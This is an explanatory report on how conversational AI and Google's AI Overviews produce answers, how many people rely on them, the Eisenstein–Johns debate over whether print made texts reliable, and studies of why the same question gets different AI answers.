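# How conversational AI may change public standards of truth

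## How AI answers are made and how many people rely on them

Conversational AI is software that replies to questions in ordinary language. It includes chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, as well as AI Overviews, the machine-written answers that Google places above many of its search results. In this report, "AI answers" means replies of both kinds. People now ask these systems many of the questions they used to take to a reference book, a newspaper or a page of web links, and that may change how they tell whether a claim is true. An AI answer can be accurate but still hard for someone else to check.

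That kind of checking depends on a public standard of truth, meaning the shared working rules by which strangers treat a claim as established, doubtful or withdrawn. Hardly anyone states these rules, but people follow them in everyday disagreements. Suppose two friends disagree about whether the Eiffel Tower opened in 1887 or 1889. They check an encyclopedia, read that construction began in 1887 and the tower opened in 1889, and accept that as the answer.

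The encyclopedia could be wrong, but it can still end the argument because it has several safeguards, which are practices that let strangers check a claim. The first is fixity, meaning that the text stays the same over time and for every reader. Both friends read the same words, as would anyone else with a copy of that edition. The entry may also cite its author's sources, so a doubter can look them up. If the date is wrong, the publisher can issue an erratum, a published notice that corrects an error in a text already in circulation. The publisher's name is on the spine, so readers know who is responsible. The friends use only fixity, but the other safeguards are part of the reason they accept the entry.

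### From question to answer

Suppose the friends ask a chatbot instead. The company's software combines the text they type, called the prompt, with its own instructions and usually with the earlier part of the conversation, so two people who type the same words may send different inputs.

A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text, turns that input into a reply one piece at a time. A piece is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every piece in its vocabulary. The software picks a likely one, adds it to the text so far, and runs the model again on the longer text. After the words "The Eiffel Tower opened in", the pieces that spell 1889 get a high probability because many training texts continue that way. This procedure does not involve looking up an entry on the tower.

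Many chatbots can also search the web before they write, and their software has to determine whether a question needs a search. *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT as a consumer product at OpenAI, on which questions lead to a search. They include questions about finance and health, and questions about people, places and things where the answer has to be current. Other questions may be answered without a search. According to InternetUA's *OpenAI заявила про стрімке зростання пошуку через ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI leaves requests to explain a term and requests for simple instructions out of its search count for this reason. A chatbot may or may not search for the year the Eiffel Tower opened, but it should search for tonight's closing time, because the hours may have changed since the model's training.

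Google decides for each search whether to show an AI Overview on its results page. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted 55,393 trending searches from a US location over 40 days in March and April 2026. Overviews appeared for 13.7% of them. The wording of a search made a large difference, with overviews appearing for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest. Google says that it holds overviews back on "sensitive, explicit, rapidly evolving, or dangerous topics", but it does not publish the criteria, so outsiders can only infer them by running searches and counting how often overviews appear.

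If the system does search, it retrieves documents and adds passages from them to the model's input, alongside the question. The model still writes one piece at a time, but the probabilities now depend on those passages too. If three retrieved pages give 1889, the model is even more likely to write 1889. AI Overviews work this way. According to Xu and colleagues, a custom version of Google's Gemini model writes the overview with material from Google's ordinary ranking system and from its Knowledge Graph, a database of facts about people, places and things.

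The last step in making an AI Overview is adding links, which are supposed to let a reader trace every claim to a particular retrieved page. But Xu and colleagues found that the linked page did not support 11.0% of the claims they checked. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, found no citations in 327 of the 3,481 overviews on health questions they collected in September 2026.

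### What the model learned and what it retrieved

An AI answer can therefore draw on two quite different stores of information, and the safeguards of print apply to them very unequally.

The first source of an answer is what the model learned in training. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit the training texts well. Engineers call these numbers the model's parametric memory. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, but it does not store the texts as documents with titles and dates, and in general nobody can trace a particular statement to the text it came from. The numbers do not change after training ends, so if a newspaper corrects a story the following week, the correction has no effect on the model until the company trains it further or replaces it.

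The second store consists of the pages the system retrieved for this one question. Each page has an address that a reader can open, and often an author and a date. If the publisher corrects a page, the next search may find the corrected version or an old copy on another site.

The Eiffel Tower's height is a convenient test case. In March 2022, workers fitted a new antenna that raised it from 324 to 330 metres. A model trained before then will give 324 if it answers without a search. A later model's training data includes both numbers, and the older one appears in decades of guidebooks and web pages. A system that retrieves the tower's own website should get 330, and it can show the reader its source.

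Google relies on this difference when it argues that AI Overviews are less prone to fabrication than other products built on language models. The argument is sound but incomplete, because a model that retrieves pages still draws on the first store. Even with five good pages in its input, it writes by predicting text and can add a detail that none of them contains. Learned and retrieved sentences look alike in the finished paragraph. References can cause the same confusion, because when a system has retrieved nothing, any book or article it names is also predicted text and may not exist.

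### How many people use AI answers

ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app each have more than a billion users, by the companies' own counts. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than 1.2 billion by December, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Gemini passed one billion monthly users in October, up from 650 million a year before, according to Rijo's (2026) *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, which draws on the results of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The two totals can't simply be added together, because one is weekly and the other monthly, many people use both products, and the totals include people who only wanted a picture or some computer code.

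OpenAI says ChatGPT's "search-like queries" amount to about a fifth of Google's volume. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has given neither the source of the Google figure nor the period and region it covers. The count includes every question that leads to a web search, so a long conversation can contribute several. It leaves out questions that ChatGPT answers from training alone, and those answers have the fewest safeguards. The search-marketing company Ahrefs, using mid-2025 data, put the figure at about 12%. Even that is a lot for a product that people at first used mostly for writing and coding.

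AI Overviews reach more people than either chatbot. Xu and colleagues cite Google's July 2025 figure of more than 2 billion users. In May 2026, Google's chief executive reported over 2.5 billion monthly users, and over one billion for AI Mode, a version of Google Search that works more like a chatbot (Pichai, *I/O 2026*, 2026). Overviews appear when someone searches, so many of the people who read them, unlike chatbot users, never chose to consult an AI. Xu and colleagues add that some may not realise a machine wrote the text. Many people do notice, however. YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people in each of six countries in June and July 2025 for the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), and 54% said they had seen an AI-generated answer to a search in the past week.

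The same survey is the best evidence of what people use AI for when they choose to use it. In the week before the survey, 34% of respondents had used a generative AI tool, nearly double the share a year earlier. Getting information was the most common purpose, at 24%. 11% had asked a factual question, and 6% had used AI to get news. Use has grown considerably since then, so these percentages are probably too low for late 2026, though the ranking of purposes may have changed less.

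### News, and who trusts the answers

AI is not the dominant source of news, the subject with the most recent survey evidence. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its annual Digital News Report, reports that weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% in 2025 to 10%. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news. Among the youngest respondents, 17% use chatbots for news, compared with 5% of the oldest. Use also varies by country, from 14% in South Korea to 4% in the UK. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, reports that the US figure stayed at 6%.

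Most of these users already follow the news closely. Weekly use is 18% among the heaviest news consumers and 7% among people who get news once a day. Users most often report asking follow-up questions about a story (42%), and 33% ask how reliable a news source is. For now, then, chatbots mostly supplement other sources, and users can compare the answers with those sources.

The 10% covers only standalone chatbots, not AI answers on search pages, according to the presenter of the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). It therefore leaves out people who see AI answers about the news only when they search. Google limits their exposure by withholding overviews from searches about breaking stories, although it shows them for background questions on the same events.

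Among people who use AI chatbots, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of the public as a whole. By comparison, 37% of the public trust most news most of the time. Using chatbots may lead some people to trust them, but the gap could also appear because people who distrust chatbots avoid them. The survey can't separate these explanations because it compares different people at one moment. The Reuters Institute leans towards the second. Using a chatbot for news takes a deliberate decision, and across countries trust and use are more closely correlated for chatbots than for social media, where people come across news while doing something else.

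People who distrust chatbots can avoid them, and many evidently do, but they will still find AI Overviews at the top of search pages. In the six-country survey, half of those who had seen such answers said they trusted them. Many also said they check the answers elsewhere when the subject is health or politics. These habits are self-reported, and people may be less careful in practice.

### Other kinds of question

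When someone asks Google a detailed health question, the first text on the page is nearly always an AI answer. Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 questions from HealthBench, a set of realistic health queries that OpenAI built to test AI systems, and 96.4% brought up an AI Overview. The questions were long and conversational, with a median of 31 words, so someone who types only the name of a drug may well see something else. The figure also doesn't measure how many people go on to ask a doctor.

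There is less evidence on how much people rely on AI for studying. In the 2025 survey, 59% of people aged 18 to 24 had used generative AI in the past week, compared with 20% of those aged 55 and over. Many of the younger group are students, but the figure covers every purpose from coursework to making pictures, so it does not show whether AI is their usual place to look something up for an essay or one aid among several.

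Google shows AI overviews for everyday facts at a rate somewhere between its rates for news and health. Most of the trending searches that Xu and colleagues tried brought up no overview, but trending searches probably include many of the fast-moving topics for which Google limits overviews. For everyday facts, phrasing matters more than subject. If the rate they found for searches phrased as questions also holds for everyday questions, the two friends would see an AI answer about two times in three when they type "When did the Eiffel Tower open?" into Google, and much less often if they type only the tower's name.

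## What print did for knowledge, and why historians disagree

The two friends could settle their argument because the encyclopedia's text was fixed. Elizabeth Eisenstein, in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* (1979), largely credited the printing press with this stability. She argued that printing gave scholars stable texts, which they could compare, correct and build on. Adrian Johns, a historian of science, replied in *The Nature of the Book* (1998) that early printed books were unreliable and that readers came to trust them only after much work by printers, booksellers and learned societies. Their disagreement bears on whether the reliability of a new medium depends more on its technology, as Eisenstein's account suggests, or on what people build around it, as Johns's does.

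### From scribes to printers

Eisenstein's argument begins with the errors that build up when people copy texts by hand. A scribe who copies a long book makes some mistakes, and the next scribe, working from that copy, repeats most of them and adds more. If each scribe adds ten, a copy ten steps from the original has about a hundred. Copies that descend from the original by different routes have different mistakes, so a reader who finds a fault in one copy can't tell the owners of the others where to look. *Was there a media revolution in fifteenth-century Europe?*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Oregon, explains that more copying meant more error, and that printing reversed this relationship.

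Manuscripts wore out with use, and even those locked away were lost to damp, vermin, theft and fire, as Eisenstein (1968) points out in *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought*, an early version of her argument. One of her examples is Lucretius's poem *On the Nature of Things*. The Italian book-hunter Poggio Bracciolini found a manuscript of it in 1417, which has since disappeared. A copy had been made, but the poem's survival remained uncertain until a printer issued it in 1473. Thirty more editions followed before 1600, leaving too many copies for a single fire to destroy the text.

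A hard-working scribe produced about two books a year, by Eisenstein's estimate, while an early printed edition usually ran to between 200 and 1,000 copies. Printers often corrected mistakes partway through a run and sold the earlier sheets anyway, and Eisenstein accepts that such variants multiplied. But most of the text was the same in every copy, and so were most of the mistakes, which made them easier to correct. A reader in Kraków who found a wrong number on page 40 could write to the printer in Basel, who could publish a correction that applied to nearly every copy sold. Eisenstein writes that Erasmus could issue a list of errata, which had not been possible for St Jerome eleven centuries earlier.

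Printing also made books cheaper, so a scholar could keep several authorities on the same desk instead of travelling between libraries, and could see where they contradicted one another. Page numbers, indexes and title pages made a passage easier to find and cite. Woodcuts and engravings let readers in different cities study the same map or diagram.

All this allowed knowledge to accumulate. A second edition could include the corrections to the first, and the next author could start from there. Eisenstein quotes the historian of science George Sarton, who held that steady progress requires exact knowledge of every previous step. Before printing, she argues, a scholar who seemed to have discovered something could not be sure whether someone else had found it first and the record had been lost. She describes "typographical fixity" as "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning",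 but she did not think it was the only cause. *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein* (Williams, 2004) quotes her rejection of single-factor explanations.

### Planetary tables and maps

Astronomical tables are good evidence for Eisenstein's argument. They are long lists of numbers that astronomers use to calculate where a planet will be on a given date. A reader can often correct a miscopied word from the sense of the sentence, but a 3 in place of an 8 looks normal. An astronomer whose prediction failed might have trouble telling whether the theory was wrong or a scribe had miscopied a number.

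Copernicus published his Sun-centred theory in 1543, and no second edition appeared until 1566. Two French historians, Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin, took the delay as evidence that printing did not speed up the acceptance of new ideas. Eisenstein disagrees, pointing to the tables that later astronomers made. In 1551 Erasmus Reinhold published the Prutenic Tables, a complete new set based on Copernicus's book, and astronomers used them widely. Johannes Kepler later constructed the Rudolphine Tables (1627) using logarithms, a method of turning long multiplications into additions that John Napier had published in Scotland. Reinhold and Kepler could each start from a printed work without finding its author or a trustworthy scribe.

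The astronomers in this case built on printed work, but they did not rely on it alone. Kepler took his planetary observations from the handwritten records of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, so some of the best data of the period had not been printed when he used it.

Maps fit the argument less neatly. Sailors' hand-drawn charts had long been more accurate than the first printed maps, which included Ptolemy's from the second century and medieval world maps. Printing therefore put worse maps in front of more people. Eisenstein thinks this helped in the end, because readers who saw conflicting maps side by side tried to reconcile them. Abraham Ortelius published the atlas that historians treat as a landmark in Antwerp in 1570. But publishing an improvement did not always make it available. Gerardus Mercator's new projection came out in 1569 and remained little known for thirty years, until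 an English mathematician published rules for constructing it.

### Johns on piracy and distrust

Johns concentrates on seventeenth-century England, and finds that readers had good reasons to doubt what they bought. In *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, a short piece written to accompany *The Nature of the Book*, he says that early printers were craftsmen who did not feel bound to follow an author's copy letter by letter. Customers expected printers to use some judgement in presenting the words. Authors who wanted to control the result had to supervise the printing themselves.

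Other printers might then copy the book without permission. Johns writes that by about 1525 these printers were producing Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of Luther's own printers. Rival publishers also copied Galileo's drawings of the Moon so quickly and carelessly that, for the rest of the century, readers had great difficulty finding a reliable edition. This example counts against the idea that printing automatically gave distant readers the same picture.

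Besides causing lost income, piracy left readers with no way of knowing whether the author named on a book would have accepted responsibility for its contents, as Worden explains in *Pens and Heads*, a review of Johns's book. People accused of piracy were usually also accused of another offense, such as corrupting the text or misrepresenting the author, according to Whiki's *Johns 1998*, a set of online reading notes on the book.

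This evidence weakens Eisenstein's argument about the reliability of printed texts more than her argument about their uniformity. A pirated edition still puts hundreds of nearly identical copies into circulation, so their owners can agree about what the text says. But they can't tell from the copies whether the author wrote it that way, and they may not know that a better edition exists.

### How people made print reliable

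Johns explains how readers came to trust print mostly through the role of organisations. London's printers and booksellers belonged to the Stationers' Company, a guild that regulated the trade. The company developed ways to give customers confidence in its members' books, according to the librarian Christopher Phipps's review in Times Higher Education, *Printing practice done by the book* (2000).

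The Royal Society, which natural philosophers founded in London in 1660, borrowed practices from the guild. The Society's officers kept a register where they could record a discovery, a technique or a paper, with the discoverer's name and the date. When a new book arrived, the Society asked one or more fellows to read it, summarise or translate it, and report back at a later meeting. Most other fellows relied on the report and never read the book. The Society's secretary, Henry Oldenburg, also published a journal, the *Philosophical Transactions*. Whiki's notes quote Johns's view that the experimental paper, the scientific journal and the book review were practical responses to the problems of print. They gave readers some reason to believe a report beyond the fact that it was printed.

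Eisenstein used Tycho Brahe as an example of fixity, but Johns uses him as a counterexample. Tycho had a press at his castle observatory and controlled the writing, printing and distribution of his work, even delivering copies by hand to noblemen and universities, according to The Austin Chronicle's *The Nature of the Book*. Few other authors had these resources. Williams quotes Johns's conclusion that the power to preserve a text comes from particular uses of printing, not from printing itself.

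The law also changed. For two and a half centuries printers generally supported government regulation because it kept their market stable. After England ended the licensing of books in 1695, the book trade's protests led to copyright, nearly two centuries after the pirated editions of Luther's Bible. Johns describes copyright as largely a way to separate authorised books from pirated ones.

Readers had to learn new habits too. In London's coffeehouses around 1670, people read pamphlets quickly, argued over them and doubted almost everything, as Johns (2010) describes in *As our Readers Go Digital*. Critics worried that untrained readers would also believe almost anything. Their remedy was to spread scholars' skills more widely, including taking notes, comparing editions and asking who had made a text and under what conditions. No widely accepted standards of good reading existed for this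 setting when John Milton defended unlicensed printing in 1644, but Johns thinks they had emerged within a century.

### How print multiplied errors

Printing could spread a mistake as widely as a correction. In 1631 the king's Bible printer left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery and was fined. Eisenstein uses the episode to illustrate standardisation, since a scribe who made the same slip would have spoiled only one copy. This error was easy to catch because readers already knew what the commandment should say.

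Scholars took much longer to correct mistakes about subjects they knew less well. In 1463 Marsilio Ficino translated writings attributed to Hermes Trismegistus, a legendary Egyptian sage. Printers issued fifteen editions before 1500 and many more in the next century. Readers took the texts for very ancient wisdom until the scholar Isaac Casaubon showed, in the early seventeenth century, that they dated from the third century AD. Eisenstein knew of such cases and wrote that printing brought "new forms of mystification" as well as enlightenment.

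Printers even spread a false history of printing. In 1588 a patriotic Dutch history by Adrien de Jonghe credited the invention to Laurens Coster of Haarlem. In the next century an English writer, Richard Atkyns, added that the king's agents had bribed a workman named Corsellis to bring the craft from Haarlem to Oxford. The story helped those who wanted printing in England to belong to the Crown. Atkyns cited a manuscript at Lambeth Palace that nobody else had seen, and others took his word that it was there. When an immigrant named Corsellis died in 1674, the headstone praised the supposed ancestor.

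By the early eighteenth century the story was almost the accepted account, according to Whiki's notes. More than two hundred years after Jonghe's book appeared, the French bibliographer Antoine Augustin Renouard went to The Hague to examine the manuscript. He found that someone had firmly crossed out the passage about Coster, but the printer had set it in type anyway. The fixity of print had allowed everyone to agree on what Jonghe's book said, but Renouard had to consult the manuscript to discredit the story. The long dispute also encouraged historians to support their claims with footnotes and other references.

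### The exchange of 2002

In February 2002 the *American Historical Review* published Eisenstein's *An Unacknowledged Revolution Revisited* alongside Johns's *How to Acknowledge a Revolution*. According to Williams, who quotes from both articles, Eisenstein found more agreement between herself and Johns than some reviewers had suggested, and called his book impressive in many respects. Johns agreed that the beginning of print culture was one of the most important episodes in Western history, and wrote that he wanted to supplement Eisenstein's book, not replace it.

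They still disagreed about what the revolution was and when it happened. Eisenstein objected that Johns conflated the spread of printing shops in the fifteenth century with the industrial presses of four hundred years later. Worden reads Johns as saying that printed books gave readers as much trouble as manuscripts until at least the nineteenth century. If they did, stable texts can't explain the intellectual changes that Eisenstein dates to the sixteenth century. Johns maintained that her approach had faults that could not easily be repaired from within. In his book he had complained that she treated fixity as inherent to print, without asking how it came about.

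Much of the disagreement depends on what would have happened if Europe had acquired presses without the organisations that later policed them. Eisenstein's account implies that scholars would still have gained a great deal, whereas Johns's suggests that they would mainly have had more books they could not trust. The early sixteenth century comes fairly close to a test, since presses were common and the Royal Society would not be founded for more than a hundred years. The results are mixed, because the period produced both pirated Luther Bibles and, within thirty years of them, Reinhold's tables.

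### What later historians made of it

According to the literary historian Peter Stallybrass, most scholars in the field think Johns finally discredited Eisenstein's thesis. Some objections are older than Johns's book. Anthony Grafton reviewed *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change* soon after it came out and criticised it for relying on other historians' work instead of archives, as Whiki's *Grafton 1980* records. He also thought Eisenstein underrated how well a text could survive hand copying. For authors, publication had hardly changed, because they still approved a clean copy and handed it over, whether to a scribe or a printer.

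Later research on manuscripts has strengthened that objection. Frasca-Spada and Jardine, in their *Introduction* to *Books and the Sciences in History*, cite work showing that medieval copying was less erratic than Eisenstein implies. They add that manuscripts remained important in the sciences long after Gutenberg, and that printed texts were still far from stable at the end of the sixteenth century. The simple picture in which every scribe adds ten errors therefore exaggerates both how much scribes erred and how much printers differed from them.

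Johns has critics too. Worden thinks Eisenstein made her case less insistently than Johns's attacks suggest. Stallybrass summarises Johns's position as the claim that printed books were no more fixed, reliable or standardised than manuscripts. Evidence of piracy supports the claim about reliability much better than the claim about fixity. Even a careless edition of 500 copies gave 500 readers nearly the same text at nearly the same time, which a scribe could not do.

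Frasca-Spada and Jardine doubt that the general question is worth asking. They think it misleading to treat manuscript, print and electronic communication as media that help or hinder knowledge, and would rather study who wrote, made, distributed and read particular books. That is a fair warning against expecting any medium to have a single effect. But Grafton, who introduced the 2002 exchange, wrote that nobody had done more than Eisenstein to shape the field, and historians who reject Eisenstein's answer often still work on the same question.

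### What follows for a new medium

Eisenstein's account suggests asking whether a new medium gives separate readers the same text and keeps that text unchanged. If it doesn't, readers can't easily compare what they have seen, and a correction to one version may be useless to someone who has another. The blog A Working Library applies this to language models, which recombine text, whereas a press reproduces it. Its author worries that the models' output could bury the original texts and make all writing look suspect. Eisenstein was more optimistic about new technology in general. According to the publisher's description of the 2005 second edition of her shorter book on printing, the cumulative processes that print set in motion will probably persist despite newer media.

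In Johns's view, a medium's early unreliability is a poor guide to what it can become. In 2009 he tried to get through two university terms on an e-reader without printing anything. The page numbers in commercial e-books did not always match those in the printed edition, which made it impossible to cite an exact passage. Johns says such citation has been the core of scholarly credibility since about 1650. Publishers could fix this problem by including the printed page numbers. Johns argues that digital reading needs its own standards, and he expects them to combine old scholarly skills with new ones.

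On this view, AI companies, libraries, journals and courts could do for AI answers something like what guilds and learned societies did for books, but they would have less time. Johns thinks page citation became essential two centuries after the first presses, whereas ChatGPT gained its huge audience in about four years.

They would also start without the fixed, shared texts that the organisations of print had. The Royal Society could record a discovery because the entry stayed as the clerk wrote it, and its fellows could report on a book because other members could open a copy and find the same argument. Piracy made it hard to know which edition to trust, but people could still examine each edition together. If an AI system writes a different answer for each reader, someone has to save the answer or make it repeatable before anyone else can review or correct it.

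## Whether the same question gets the same answer

Suppose the two friends type their question about the Eiffel Tower into the same chatbot on separate phones. An encyclopedia would show them both the same text, but the chatbot's two replies will almost certainly be worded differently. The replies will still agree on most simple facts, though on some questions one friend will get a "yes" and the other a "no".

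When a system gives different answers to the same question asked repeatedly, researchers call this run-to-run variation. A provider could easily remove some of the causes, but removing others would slow the system down or make its answers worse.

### Why the answers differ

Most chatbots choose their words partly at random. The model scores the candidates for the next word. The software then divides each score by a setting called temperature and converts the results into probabilities, as the programming site Real Python explains. The temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours high scores.

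Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The most famous sight in Paris is the", only "Eiffel" and "Louvre" can follow, and the model scores "Eiffel" two points higher. At temperature T, the probability of "Eiffel" is e^(2/T) ÷ (e^(2/T) + 1). When T is 1, the probability is 88%, so about one answer in eight would be the Louvre. When T is 2, it falls to 73%. As T approaches 0, the probability approaches 100%, and software with a temperature of 0 takes the highest-scoring word.

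Providers leave this randomness in on purpose. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, sets the temperature to 1 by default and recommends values near 0 for analytical questions. OpenAI's help page *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?* tells developers to expect different answers at any temperature above 0. A provider could switch to 0 for factual questions with almost no extra computation, but a chatbot that used 0 for every question would give everyone who asked for cat names the same suggestions. Ordinary users can't change the temperature, and some developers no longer can either. According to Real Python, Anthropic rejects any value other than 1 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

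Even at a temperature of 0, answers can differ because of rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ returns 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but it returns 0.1 if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ before adding the 0.1.

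A chatbot's server adds numbers in different orders because it handles many people's requests in batches. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a sum of four numbers, a, b, c and d. When a request is alone on the chip, two processors share the work, and the chip computes (a + b) + (c + d). When three other requests arrive, each processor has enough to do without splitting a sum, and the chip adds a, b, c and d in order. The two totals may differ in their last digits. This rarely matters, but if two candidate words have almost equal scores, it can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

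The wording of an answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment. Horace He and colleagues argued this in September 2025 in *Connectionism*, the research blog of the AI company Thinking Machines. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes their conclusion that varying server load is the main reason identical prompts get different answers, and adds that the problem also affects servers with other kinds of chip. According to the forum post, they ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of 0 and got 80 different texts. After they made the chip add numbers in a fixed order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

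The fix can slow a server considerably, because a fixed order is often not the fastest one. Zhao and colleagues found that the usual method cut the amount of text a server could produce by up to 74%. In one test with 32 requests, a single step took 88.4 milliseconds instead of 19.4. Their own method, which keeps the batch at a constant size by filling empty places with dummy requests, took 32.6. It suits large jobs that keep the server full, but most of the work is wasted when few people are asking questions. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that when only one of 11 requests needed a repeatable answer, the usual method put the whole batch through the slower procedure, and output fell by 56%. *EigenAI* (2026) reports only about 1.8% more delay for a system designed for repeatable output. These tests used different models and software, so the low figure does not show that every provider could keep the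 delay that small.

Changing the arithmetic is not enough, because a server also splits up long prompts and reuses stored intermediate results, and these steps must be repeatable too (*Vosti*, 2026). Providers promise developers much less than full repeatability. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* says developers can send a seed, a number that makes the random draws repeat, and get "(mostly)" the same output. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its own cloud service, warns that some variation is still "not uncommon" with the same seed, and that allowing longer answers generally increases it.

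When a chatbot searches the web, it can also find different pages each time. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, repeatedly sent 651 questions about home internet service to a small OpenAI model with web search. The model rewrote each question into about four search queries, and it wrote new ones every time. Between two runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. Random word choice therefore affects both the search queries and the text of the answer. A provider could reuse the earlier search results when someone repeats a question, but the answer might then be out of date.

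Model updates change answers for everyone, usually without any sign in the answer. OpenAI tells developers that it may change the numerical setup of its servers a few times a year, and it gives them a code, the system fingerprint, that shows when this has happened. Replacing the whole model is a bigger change. Anthropic lists such launches in dated release notes, including that of Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026, but a reader can't compare the old and new models without putting the same questions to both. A provider could keep old versions running, but they would occupy chips and retain whatever errors the new version would have fixed.

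Finally, the answer may depend on who is asking. Besides the earlier conversation, the model's input can include the user's location and saved preferences. Unlike the other causes, this can produce a consistent difference between two people's answers. Each could ask ten times, get consistent answers, and never find out that the other's were different. A provider could leave out personal details, but then the chatbot could not say which nearby pharmacy is open.

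There is little evidence on the size of this effect. In *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent the same questions from Germany and the United States. The average difference between countries was small, though about one question in six showed a larger gap on at least one system. They did not log in, so they could not measure the effect of a user's history or preferences.

### How to measure agreement

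Researchers usually compare answers that contain lists, because they can count the items. The Jaccard index is the number of items that appear in both lists divided by the number of distinct items in the two lists combined. It runs from 0, for lists with nothing in common, to 1, for lists with the same items in any order.

Suppose the friends ask what to see in Paris and receive these replies:

| Place in list | First friend | Second friend |
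|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eiffel Tower | Louvre |
| 2 | Louvre | Eiffel Tower |
| 3 | Notre-Dame | Notre-Dame |
| 4 | Musée d'Orsay | Sacré-Cœur |

Three sights appear in both lists, and five different sights appear altogether, so the Jaccard index is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. This is lower than the share of each list that also appears in the other, which is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75, because the five sights include both the one that dropped out and the one that replaced it.

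First-item agreement compares only the first item in each list. It is 1 if the two items match and 0 if they do not, so this pair scores 0. The average over many pairs is the share whose first items match. This measure is useful because many people will act on the first recommendation.

A system can give one answer most of the time and still differ between two runs quite often. If it puts the Eiffel Tower first in 80% of runs and the Louvre first in 20%, two runs both begin with the tower 0.8² = 64% of the time and both begin with the Louvre 0.2² = 4% of the time. The first item is therefore the same in 68% of cases and different in 32%.

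### Sixty thousand answers

In July 2026, Busch-Geertsema and colleagues put 200 prompts to the public websites of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search. They ran each prompt 50 times on each system from each of the two countries, for 60,000 responses in total. Each set of 50 runs usually took only a few minutes. Two responses to the same prompt named different first items 32% of the time, and the average Jaccard index was 0.60, the same as for the two Paris lists.

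An average of 68% could come from an 80–20 split on every prompt, or from six prompts in ten always getting the same first item while the other four agree in only 20% of pairs. The real data are spread out more like the second case. In 26% of the combinations of prompt, system and country, the first item never changed in 50 runs, so the remaining combinations must agree in about 57% of pairs on average. In seven combinations out of ten, the most common first item led the runner-up by at least 40 percentage points, and someone who repeated one of those questions eight times would almost always find the most common item. Where the top two were within 10 points of each other, eight runs were enough to identify the more common one only about half the time.

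Answers to objective questions were more stable than answers to subjective ones. The researchers measured stability with rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that compares the order of two lists and gives most weight to the top. The average was 0.69, and after adjustment for other features, objective prompts scored about 0.2 higher than subjective ones. The subject made little difference, so answers about health or science are not necessarily steadier than answers about products. Answers were also steadier for prompts that the researchers wrote than for prompts from existing collections, one of which consists of real conversations with ChatGPT. Tests that use questions written by researchers may therefore make chatbots look more consistent than they are in everyday use.

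All the prompts called for a list. The researchers rejected questions with a single answer, such as who carried the US flag at the 2014 Olympics, so the 32% figure does not apply to questions like what year the Eiffel Tower opened. Some of the disagreement is also trivial. In 41% of the pairs with different first items, each list contained the other's first item further down, as in the Paris example. That difference would not mislead either friend if the question was what to see in Paris. But in another 23% of these pairs, neither list included the other's first item.

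Answers varied more between chatbots than when the same chatbot was asked again. Average rank-biased overlap was 0.69 within a chatbot and 0.51 between chatbots. One prompt asked for three folk sports from Karnataka, a state in India. ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala, a buffalo race, first in every response. Perplexity never mentioned it and named the same three other sports in all 100 of its responses. Someone who repeated the question to Perplexity would have found it consistent and had no reason to suspect that other people were getting a different list.

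### Changed words and changed verdicts

Two AI answers rarely match word for word. In *Ask Again*, fewer than one pair of responses in 1,500 did. But if one person reads that the Eiffel Tower "opened in 1889" and another reads that it "first welcomed visitors in 1889", they have the same answer. Different wording makes an answer harder to quote, and a small change can add or remove a useful qualification, but it doesn't necessarily leave two readers with different beliefs.

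For well-known facts, the substance of the answers varies very little. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI*, asked five AI search systems for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. Four got every one right. Google's AI Overviews made one mistake, giving Atlanta, the capital of the US state of Georgia, as the capital of the country. The study measured accuracy and did not test whether repeating a question changed the answer, but systems that are almost always right must also almost always give the same answer.

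The same researchers found much less agreement on a set of questions taken from real ChatGPT conversations that called for a yes, a no or a mixed verdict. They asked each question at the start, after five minutes and after 24 hours, and another language model classified each answer as yes, no or mixed. With the temperature set to 0 wherever possible, the verdict changed within five minutes on 9% to 27% of questions, depending on the system.

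One question was whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre. The AI Overview's first answer was no, which is correct, and it listed the regions that do border Soria. Five minutes later the answer was yes, with a description of where the two supposedly meet, and it was yes again the next day. Two people who checked at different times could each have found a confidently worded paragraph on Google that supported their side.

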